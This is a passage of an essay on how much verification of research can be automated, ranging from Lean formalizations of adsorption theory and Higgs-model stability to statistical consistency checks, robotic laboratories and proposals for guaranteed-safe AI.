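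Asking mathematicians about their experience does not solve this problem. Anna Brandenberger, Hanna Mularczyk and Dora Woodruff surveyed graduate students and postdocs for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), because early-career researchers have the most at stake personally. Such a survey can show how young researchers use AI and what worries them, but if the newcomer on the Lean forum was right, people are poor judges of what they have failed to learn.

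### What trials of learning with AI show

Controlled trials give better evidence, but the closest ones concern programmers and schoolchildren. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. A random half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50%, against 67% for the others, and the gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors. The AI group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance.

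This partly supports the worry, because finding errors in code is similar to finding errors in a formal statement, and it was the skill that suffered most when a machine did the work. But the trial was short, and the quiz came straight afterwards. It measured whether people learned a new skill, so it cannot show whether experts lose skills they already have. It also had no group that practised finding errors without writing the code themselves, which people who consider the skills narrow would recommend.

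How people use the assistant also matters. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, participants who asked it to explain things learned more than those who had it write the code. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found a similar difference in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), a trial with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice scores even more and largely avoided the harm.

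School exercises are very different from research, and neither trial followed people for years. Still, the two trials together make it unlikely that someone who only asks a model for proofs will learn to judge them well without being taught. Direct teaching might work, but someone would have to provide it.

### How institutions test for understanding

Conferences and universities have started to test whether authors understand their own papers. STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing and one of the leading conferences in its field, changed its rules for 2027 because AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Its programme committee of 99 people feared a flood of submissions, a drop in quality, and talks by speakers who could not answer basic questions. The new rules are experiments:

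- Each author may appear on at most five submissions.
- Authors must be human and give their names, so that they stand behind the work.
- All submissions are public, which discourages unfinished drafts and lets reviewers use AI without breaching confidentiality.
- Each paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains it.
- Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but they must disclose substantive use and remain responsible for the results.

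Authors may also use AI to prepare their slides, but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

Despite the limit on submissions, STOC's public list has 1,665 papers. The conference had received about 800 in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time. The video is a more interesting test, but a weak one on its own, because an author can rehearse an explanation that a model wrote and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask why a hypothesis is necessary.

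Hiring committees can ask such questions in job interviews. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes a group of theory faculty who ask hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones, and to test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them. The group suggests a "chalk talk" at the blackboard or longer interviews about the mathematics. Fortnow thinks this is reasonable advice, and asks why it took AI to make departments put quality over quantity.

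Some European employers already work this way. Huiberts reports in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that every hiring committee she has served on asked candidates for three papers, though only one or two of the jobs she applied for did. Limiting the number of papers reduces the reward for producing many quickly, but a candidate could still submit three that a machine wrote, so the questions about understanding matter more than the limit. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) would extend such questioning to graduate education through more talks, discussion and oral examinations.

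Oral examinations take a lot of experts' time. *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to automate them with a system that writes an exam from a manuscript and grades the author's answers under supervision. The system is meant to measure the "capacity to verify", the knowledge and reasoning needed to assess one's own contribution critically. In a study with 31 researchers, its scores predicted which papers the participants had written with an AUC of 0.90. This means that a randomly chosen exam on a participant's own paper would score higher than a randomly chosen exam on somebody else's about 90% of the time. The result is promising, but recognizing an author is easier than measuring whether that author could find a subtle mistake.

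All these tests reward people for understanding what they publish, but they don't necessarily give anyone a reason to prove things without a machine. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians, recommends that mathematics keep opportunities that don't depend on AI tools. It also recommends that departments value the expertise people gain from independent proofs and partial progress, even when AI-generated work overlaps with them. Under that policy, a hiring committee would still give a student credit for a year spent on a problem that a model then solved in an afternoon.

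That policy makes sense if judgement comes from proving theorems. If direct teaching works just as well, the student's year would be an inefficient way to train a checker, though there could be other reasons to value it.

### An experiment with planted errors

The planted errors that would test AI reviewers could also show whether people need proving experience. Researchers would ask three groups to find them:

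- research mathematicians who work on the subject of the statements
- research mathematicians from other subjects
- graduates in mathematics or computer science who have never done research, but have had several weeks of training in testing definitions on examples

Everyone would take the same short Lean course. Some errors would come from Lean's conventions, like the division that Tao missed, and others would be mathematical, like a definition that is too loose.

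If the skills are narrow, the trained graduates should do about as well as the mathematicians on both kinds of error. If judgement comes from general experience of proving things, both groups of mathematicians should do better than the graduates on the mathematical errors. If only the specialists do better, knowledge of the subject matters more than proving experience, and people might acquire that knowledge in other ways.

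People who become mathematicians may have been good at spotting errors to begin with, so this comparison cannot show what caused the difference. A longer trial could do so by randomly assigning new graduate students who agreed to take part to spend part of their first year either proving theorems without AI or studying and testing definitions while AI systems wrote the proofs. Both groups would put in the same hours and take the same test at the end, and again a few years later. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, about 40 students in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points.

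The test should include errors that the best AI reviewers miss, since people will still have to catch those. Trained graduates might catch 95% of ordinary mistakes but add nothing if a model would have caught the same ones. If students who had proved theorems by hand found noticeably more of the errors that AI misses than other students did, departments would have a practical reason to keep teaching people to prove things that machines can prove faster.

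## Whether empirical science can have anything like a proof checker

A formal proof contains everything a program needs to check it, but a paper reporting an empirical result does not. Suppose a paper reports that one gram of a porous powder has a surface area of 1,200 square metres. A reader might find no mistake in the paper, and the figure could still be wrong because the powder was damp, someone mixed up two samples, or gas does not settle on this powder in the way the standard theory assumes. The reader could not discover these errors from the paper alone, because the relevant facts are in the laboratory.

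Machines can still check whether a paper's equations follow from its theory, whether its reported numbers are consistent with each other, and whether its code produces those numbers from its data. An automated laboratory can also repeat the measurement. Each check replaces part of an expert's work, but the validator's dilemma remains for the parts experts still have to do.

### Fetzer's argument

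The best-known argument that a proof can never reach the physical world is in the philosopher James Fetzer's *Program verification* (1988). De Millo and his co-authors had objected that nobody reads proofs about programs, but Fetzer's objection would hold even if everybody did. One can prove that an algorithm sorts every possible list because an algorithm is a logical structure, but a running program is a physical process, and no proof can rule out a power cut or a faulty chip. Abstract machines can't overheat or explode, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* points out. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable way of guaranteeing how programs perform is "not even a theoretical possibility".

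In the letter *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989), ten computer scientists called Fetzer's article ill-informed, irresponsible and dangerous. They said that nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee and that Fetzer was attacking a straw man. Fetzer replied that he was attacking the position of C. A. R. Hoare, one of the field's founders, who had written that people can in principle work out all the consequences of running a program from its text by deduction alone. Fetzer also denied having called verification useless. He had argued that proofs about physical systems depend on assumptions that only experience can support.

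The logician Jon Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, treated the dispute as a question about applied mathematics. An engineer who calculates that a bridge will hold has proved something about a mathematical model of the bridge, and the result is useful if the model fits. Barwise used the term "Fallacy of Identification" for confusing a model with the thing it models. He thought the gap between the two was no larger for computers than for other applications of mathematics, and probably smaller, because people build computers and know how they work.

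One can test this by measuring how often machines depart from their models. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported finding a few processor cores per several thousand machines that silently gave wrong answers. So Fetzer was right that the gap exists, even for the computers that run proof assistants, but such faults are rare.

The argument rules out certainty, but a proof's usefulness depends on how well the model fits, which varies enormously between subjects. Manufacturers design chips to match a model and discard those that visibly don't, whereas nobody designed powder surfaces or cancer cells to match a theory.

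### Deductions inside a theory

Machines can check a deduction in chemistry or physics almost as well as one in mathematics. Tyler Josephson's group at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, did this for adsorption, the sticking of gas molecules to a surface, which chemists use to measure the surface area of powders. *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover* (Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues, 2022) begins with a theory that Irving Langmuir published in 1918.

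Langmuir pictured a surface with a fixed number of sites, each of which can hold one molecule. Let S be the concentration of empty sites, A the concentration of occupied sites, and p the pressure of the gas. Molecules land at a rate k₁pS and leave at a rate k₂A, where k₁ and k₂ are constants. At equilibrium the two rates are equal:

k₁pS = k₂A

Writing K for k₁/k₂ gives A = KpS, so the fraction of sites that are occupied is

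A/(S + A) = KpS/(S + KpS) = Kp/(1 + Kp)

If K is 2 per bar, for example, half the sites are full at 0.5 bar and 80% at 2 bar.

Textbooks often run the assumptions and the algebra together. Lean accepts the conclusion only if the author states every premise.

| Premise | Kind | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules land at a rate proportional to the pressure and the number of empty sites | Physical | Some sites attract molecules more strongly than others |
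| Molecules leave at a rate proportional to the number of occupied sites | Physical | Neighbouring molecules hold one another in place |
| The two rates are equal | Physical | The researcher took the reading too early |
| Each site is empty or holds one molecule | Physical | A second layer forms on top |
| K = k₁/k₂, and the occupied fraction is A/(S + A) | Definition | It cannot be false, only unhelpful |
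| S and k₂ are not zero | Mathematical | The surface is completely full, or molecules never leave |

Lean verifies that the conclusion follows from these premises, but a chemist has to judge whether the four physical premises are true of a particular powder.

Even this limited check catches mistakes. The manuscript that Bobbin and colleagues sent to a journal had a typo in the prose derivation, with S in place of the total concentration of sites. Lean would have rejected the line immediately, but the authors and referees all missed the typo, and a reader of the preprint found it.

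The group also formalized BET theory, which chemists normally use for surface areas and which Stephen Brunauer, Paul Emmett and Edward Teller published in 1938. The theory allows molecules to pile up in any number of layers. Its derivation adds up infinitely many terms, x + x² + x³ + …, and the sum is finite only if x is less than 1. In *LeanBET*, a later paper from the group, Ugwuanyi, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out that the original derivation lacked this condition. Bobbin and colleagues also had trouble with the 1938 argument for a later step, so they assumed its conclusion instead of proving it.

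Bobbin and colleagues wrote of their proofs that "this verification does not extend to the external world". When one of them described the finished proof to an experimentalist, the experimentalist replied, "but BET isn't accurate." The objection was correct, because real surfaces often break the theory's assumptions.

### An error in particle physics

In physics, formalization has already shown that a widely cited theorem is false. Joseph Tooby-Smith started Physlib, a Lean library meant to do for physics what Mathlib does for mathematics. He wanted to add a standard 2006 result about the two-Higgs-doublet model, a popular extension of the accepted theory of particle physics, and expected the work to be routine. Tooby-Smith (2026) explains in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* that the theorem was supposed to establish when the model is stable,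 meaning that its energy cannot fall without limit.

The energy depends on the overall size r of the fields and on a direction k, a vector of length at most 1:

V = r × J₂(k) + r² × J₄(k)

J₂ and J₄ are functions that depend on the model's parameters. The argument for the 2006 theorem was that the model is stable exactly when, in every direction, either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative. This condition looks right because it guarantees a lowest energy in each direction. Where J₂ is negative, that energy is −J₂²/(4J₄).

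But the lowest energies in different directions need not have a common lower bound. In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)², which together meet the 2006 condition. In the directions with k₁ = cos t and k₂ = −sin t, the lowest energy is about −100 when t = 0.1 and −10,000 when t = 0.01. It keeps falling without bound as t shrinks towards zero, so the model is unstable.

Tooby-Smith expects the error to have little effect on later work, since it concerns only models on the border between stable and unstable, and many physicists look only at the J₄ part of the energy. He believes it is the first non-trivial error found in a physics paper through formalization. He finds the error worrying because the paper was one of the first research papers that anyone tried to formalize. One paper can't give an error rate, but he had chosen this one partly because it seemed likely to be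 correct, so the result is not reassuring.

*AxQM* (2026), which describes a collection of formal problems in quantum mechanics, argues that physics in some ways needs such checking more than mathematics does, because physicists seldom write with mathematical rigour. This is a fair point about derivations, but physicists can often compare their conclusions with experiments, which will expose some bad derivations that no one has checked.

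### What people must judge about a theory

AI systems now write formal proofs in physics quickly. *Transmission representation of the Josephson free energy beyond the short-junction limit* (2026), a paper about superconductors, has a Lean formalization that its author asked an AI agent to attempt in August. Within days, the formalization had replaced an earlier set of computer algebra checks. The project has about 33,000 lines of Lean and only about 1,000 lines of numerical physics. Most usefully for readers, each main result comes with a list of its hypotheses, sorted into model assumptions, physical conditions and technical conditions. Other physicists can go straight to the model assumptions, which Lean cannot judge.

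A mathematician directed an AI system in a similar way for *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026), which concerns an equation that physicists use for hot, electrically charged gases. The paper states that Lean cannot rule out specification errors in either physics or mathematics. In physics, a statement can also express exactly what its author intended and still be wrong about nature.

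*The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) illustrates the difference with a particle that has a positive mass m and a velocity v. The paper defines the particle's kinetic energy as ½mv² and proves in Lean that this is never negative. The proof is valid, and the definition is the intended one. But for a proton travelling at nearly the speed of light, ½mv² is far less than the actual kinetic energy. The proof would still pass Lean's check if someone applied the theorem to that proton.

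They also warn about theorems that sound like physical laws but only repeat a definition. Bobbin and colleagues define an ideal gas as one that obeys PV = nRT, the usual law relating its pressure, volume, amount and temperature. From this they deduce that PV stays constant if the temperature and the amount of gas do not change. By contrast, a theorem named `ideal_gas_law` that merely extracted PV = nRT from the definition would establish nothing, though it would look just as impressive in a list of results.

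### Reported numbers

A program can also check whether the numbers in a paper are consistent with one another. In psychology, authors usually report a test statistic, the degrees of freedom (a number related to the sample size), and a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. The first two numbers determine the p-value, so a program can recalculate it. Suppose a paper reports t(28) = 1.90, p < .05. The correct two-sided p-value is about 0.07, so the result does not meet the usual threshold for statistical significance.

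Michèle Nuijten and colleagues wrote a program called statcheck that does this automatically. In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology* (2016), they applied it to more than 250,000 p-values from eight major journals, published between 1985 and 2013. Half of the papers with p-values it could check contained at least one inconsistent p-value. In one paper in eight, the inconsistency may have changed a conclusion about significance. The error rate for individual p-values was much lower, because a paper that reports many of them has more chances to contain an error. Statcheck raises some false alarms, for example when authors have corrected a p-value for multiple tests, and it can only read results in the standard format.

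Nick Brown and James Heathers found an even simpler check, which they describe in *The GRIM Test* (2017). Suppose 28 people answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and the paper gives the mean as 5.19. The 28 answers must add up to a whole number, and 28 × 5.19 = 145.32. The nearest possible totals are 145 and 146:

145/28 = 5.18 and 146/28 = 5.21

No set of 28 whole-number answers has a mean that rounds to 5.19, so the paper must contain a mistake.

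But the calculation cannot show what caused the error. If one person skipped the question, there were only 27 answers, and 140/27 does round to 5.19. The mean would then be correct and the sample size wrong. The authors may instead have made a typing error or invented the data. Brown and Heathers could apply the test to 71 of the 260 papers they examined, and 36 of the 71 had at least one impossible mean. They asked for the data behind 21 papers and received them for nine. All nine contained at least one reporting error, and three needed extensive corrections.

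Like a kernel, these programs are fast, anyone can run them, and the author's reputation doesn't affect the result. However, they can only detect errors. A theorem follows from the axioms if a kernel accepts its proof, whereas passing GRIM shows only that a paper's means are possible. Someone who invents 28 answers and averages them correctly will pass every time, and so will an AI system that runs both programs before it submits a paper.

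### Data and code

Crystallographers have gone furthest towards automatic checking of data. They work out where the atoms in a crystal are from the way it scatters X-rays, and since the 1990s they have reported the result in a standard file that software can read. The International Union of Crystallography runs a service called checkCIF, which applies hundreds of tests to this file. It warns the author if, for example, two atoms are impossibly close together or the structure has a symmetry that the author overlooked. Journals expect authors to correct or explain the most serious alerts.

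This works because every paper reports the same kind of object and the laws of physics allow few arrangements of atoms. A large fraud still got through the checks. In January 2010 the editors of *Acta Crystallographica Section E* announced the retraction of at least 70 structures by two groups at Jinggangshan University in China. The authors had taken genuine measurements of known crystals and changed one or more atoms, so that each paper seemed to report a new compound. The editors could expose the false structures later because the files were still available when better tests were developed. An ordinary paper published without data can't be rechecked in this way.

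Code raises a different problem, which the powder's surface area illustrates. Ugwuanyi and colleagues describe a study by Johannes Osterrieth and others in which 61 laboratories calculated surface areas from the same measurements. For some materials, the highest answer was more than five times the lowest. BET theory holds only over part of the pressure range, and the laboratories had chosen different parts. Osterrieth's team therefore wrote a program, BETSI, that tries every range of consecutive measurements, discards those that break a set of rules, and picks one of the rest.

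LeanBET is a version of this program with proofs about what it does. Ugwuanyi and colleagues proved that their code considers every possible range for any number of measurements; 40 measurements, for example, give 780 ranges. Ordinary tests could not establish this, because they cover only the cases someone has tried. The team also proved that the line the program fits has the smallest possible squared error. The proofs are about exact real numbers, while the program calculates with rounded ones, but the rounding is tiny compared with experimental noise. On 18 of 19 test materials, LeanBET and BETSI agreed as closely as the computer's arithmetic allowed. On the other, they differed by 0.03% for unknown reasons.

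An early version of LeanBET joined neighbouring measurements with straight lines, while BETSI uses a smooth curve. Both methods satisfied every theorem but sometimes gave different surface areas, which the group noticed only because they compared their results with BETSI's. In *Benchmarking Energy Calculations Using Formal Proofs* (2025), about an earlier program for simulating molecules, the group had written that their confidence came from their theorems and not from agreement with a benchmark. *LeanBET* calls tests a critical part of development. The later view is more convincing, because a specification rarely settles every choice that affects the answer.

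If all 61 laboratories used LeanBET, they would get the same number from the same data. They could still all be wrong about the powder, since the theory or the rule for choosing a range may not suit it.

### People and AI checking social science

Most papers have no verified code, so someone has to run the authors' program and look for mistakes. In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility in Quantitative Social Science* (2025), Abel Brodeur and colleagues tested how well AI helps with this. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some could use it as they liked, and the rest had an AI system do the work with as little guidance as possible. Each team tried to reproduce the results of a published paper and find errors in its analysis.

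Teams without AI reproduced the results as often as AI-assisted teams, and 57 percentage points more often than AI-led teams. On average, they also found 0.7 more major errors per team than AI-assisted teams and 1.1 more than AI-led teams.

The AI-led teams' poor results are out of date, because they used 2024 versions of ChatGPT and current agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The result for the AI-assisted teams may hold up longer, because it depends on how people behave. These teams had the same kind of expertise as the teams without AI but found fewer major errors, possibly because they looked less closely at code the AI had already checked. A better model might reduce the harm from that habit by missing fewer errors, or make the habit worse by giving people even less reason to look.

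### Experiments run by robots

Finding out whether a claim about the world is true eventually requires an experiment. Katherine Roper and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*, used software to search 12,260 papers for statements about how drugs change gene activity in breast cancer. They selected 74 statements, which two teams tested on two types of cancer cell using Eve, a robotic laboratory system. The study found significant evidence that 43 of the results were repeatable under the same conditions, but only 22 held up across teams or conditions.

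The other 52 statements may still be true. A drug may affect one type of cell and not another, or work only at a different dose. So when a replication fails, scientists argue about whether the conditions were close enough to the original, and settling the argument takes people who know the cells. A counterexample in mathematics leaves much less room for such arguments.

Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) that a robotic laboratory called A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. A-Lab mixed and heated powders, measured how the products scattered X-rays, and used software to identify them. Josh Leeman and colleagues went through the products in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no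 new materials.

Much of the dispute was about how atoms are arranged. Two metals in a crystal may each occupy their own sites, or they may share the same sites at random. The two arrangements give similar X-ray patterns, but the ordered one typically has some extra faint peaks. A-Lab's targets were ordered compounds, but Leeman and colleagues argued that many of the products were known, disordered versions, and that automatic analysis of these patterns was not yet reliable. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, conceded that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve.

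The robot's experiments and X-ray data were real, but people with years of experience making and analysing such compounds still had to find the mistake. This is the validator's dilemma in its original form, because these experts had learned to read the patterns by doing the work A-Lab was built to take over.

### A test that can stand in for an expert

Laboratory tests come closest to a proof checker in cases like protein design. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 24, 2026) reports that OpenAI's general-purpose models designed new proteins meant to bind to five chosen targets. Specialized models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. Laboratory tests showed evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026), which summarizes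 a report by Nature.

This is better evidence than A-Lab's 41 out of 58, although the success rate is much lower. A binding test measures a narrow property and gives a fairly clear result, so chemists do not need to understand why the model produced a design. An 11% rate is also high enough to be useful. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that tests 20 has about a 90% chance (1 − 0.89²⁰) of finding at least one that binds.

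Unlike a kernel, every laboratory test has an error rate. Suppose a test detects 95% of the proteins that bind and wrongly passes 2% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 designs of which 11% bind, it will pass about 105 that bind and 18 that don't, so 15% of the apparent successes are false. If only 1% of the designs bind, it will pass about 10 that bind and 20 that don't, so about two-thirds of the apparent successes are false. A second test of a different kind would remove most of these mistakes, at extra cost.

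A protein that binds to its target may still fail as a medicine, because it might also bind to other things in the body, break down within minutes or cause an immune reaction. Each of these problems needs its own test, and the later tests, in animals and people, are slow and expensive. The model can produce designs far faster than anyone can fully test them.

### The hope for explicit models of the world

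Optimists expect to automate much more of this. Researchers can already preregister a study by publishing their prediction and method of analysis before they collect data. For Langmuir's theory, they might predict that 80% of the sites on a certain powder will be full at 2 bar, give or take 3%. An automated laboratory could follow the registered method exactly, and a program could report whether the prediction held. This would prevent people from adjusting the analysis after seeing the results, just as the challenge file in Lean's Comparator stops an author from changing the theorem. Krippendorf and colleagues would also use formal methods to check the reasoning that connects an instrument's reading to the quantity it is supposed to measure.

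*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending this approach to AI safety. It argues that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the model. For a robotic chemistry laboratory, the specification might require the chance of releasing a poisonous gas to be below one in a million per experiment. The world model would have to cover every reaction that could produce the gas.

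The proposal has a good answer to the complaint that nobody can model the whole world. The model needs only enough detail for the specification, and it can err on the side of caution. If chemists don't know how much gas a reaction gives off, the model can assume the most that the ingredients could produce. The proposal also puts the premises in writing, so critics can attack them one by one.

But the guarantee holds only to the extent that the model is accurate, as Fetzer would have said, and very small probabilities are hard to confirm by testing. If a laboratory runs n experiments without an accident, it can be 95% confident that the accident rate is below about 3/n. Confirming a rate below one in a million this way takes about three million accident-free experiments, under conditions like those in which people will use the system, so confidence in such a figure has to come mostly from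 the theory behind the model.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) doubts that such theories exist for most of the dangers people worry about. He points out that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, a verifier would need accurate data about the world's initial state. The first objection is weaker when a cautious, partial model is enough, as it may be for a sealed room of known chemicals. The second is harder to avoid, because someone has to confirm that the room is sealed and the bottles are labelled correctly.

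In the discussion below Dickson's post, a proponent replied that people can design systems to be verifiable instead of having to verify existing ones. The proponent expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026 and thought this would lead to a surge of uses in safety. AI systems have since written a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so provers are no longer scarce. If safety guarantees for physical systems remain rare, that will be good evidence that proving was never the main obstacle. Another reader, though enthusiastic about programs that carry proofs of their own correctness, found the proposals that Dickson criticizes "wildly unrealistic".

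The difficulty is greatest in biology. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that some proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because people do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. A cautious model offers little help, because if nobody can tell which DNA sequences are dangerous, it would have to rule out nearly all of them.

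Young goes further in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* and argues that specifying correct behaviour has limits in principle. For example, even simple forms of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. This obstacle is less serious than the shortage of reliable premises, because engineers routinely solve many practical cases of NP-complete problems, and designers can keep to the easy ones.

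### What each kind of check leaves to people

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI will improve fastest at the parts of science that a program can grade, such as derivations and code. It will improve more slowly at judging whether a theory suits a powder, or whether two experiments are similar enough to compare. More and more papers would then pass every automatic check, without a matching increase in anyone's ability to tell which are true.

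A certificate can even do harm if people think it covers more than it does. Krippendorf and colleagues say formalization might have negative value in history, for example, because a formal argument would make premises that nobody can establish look certain. They also fear that physicists who leave formalization to AI will lose the judgement needed to choose good definitions.

The dilemma therefore remains to a different degree for each part of an empirical paper, and different results would reduce it.

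| Part of the paper | What experts still have to judge | What would reduce their work |
|---|---|---|
| Deductions from a theory | Whether the premises hold for the system in question | AI systems that predict, before anyone measures, where a standard theory will fail |
| Reported numbers | Whether the numbers come from real measurements | Instruments that sign their raw readings, so that a program can trace every mean back to them |
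| Data and code | Whether the analysis suits the question | A repeat of Brodeur's trial in which current agents find at least as many major errors as people working without AI |
| The experiment itself | Whether it measured what it was supposed to measure | Automated laboratories whose conclusions hold up when outside specialists examine them |

The last row matters most, and a larger study modeled on the A-Lab dispute could test it. Researchers could draw several hundred claims at random from one field, such as new materials, and give each to two automated laboratories with different instruments and software. Specialists would examine the same samples without knowing what the machines had concluded. If the laboratories rarely agreed on a wrong answer, their agreement could replace a specialist's verdict for claims of that kind. If they often made the same mistake, as two programs might if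 both overlooked disorder in crystals, a third laboratory with similar software would add little, and the field would still need people who had made such materials themselves.
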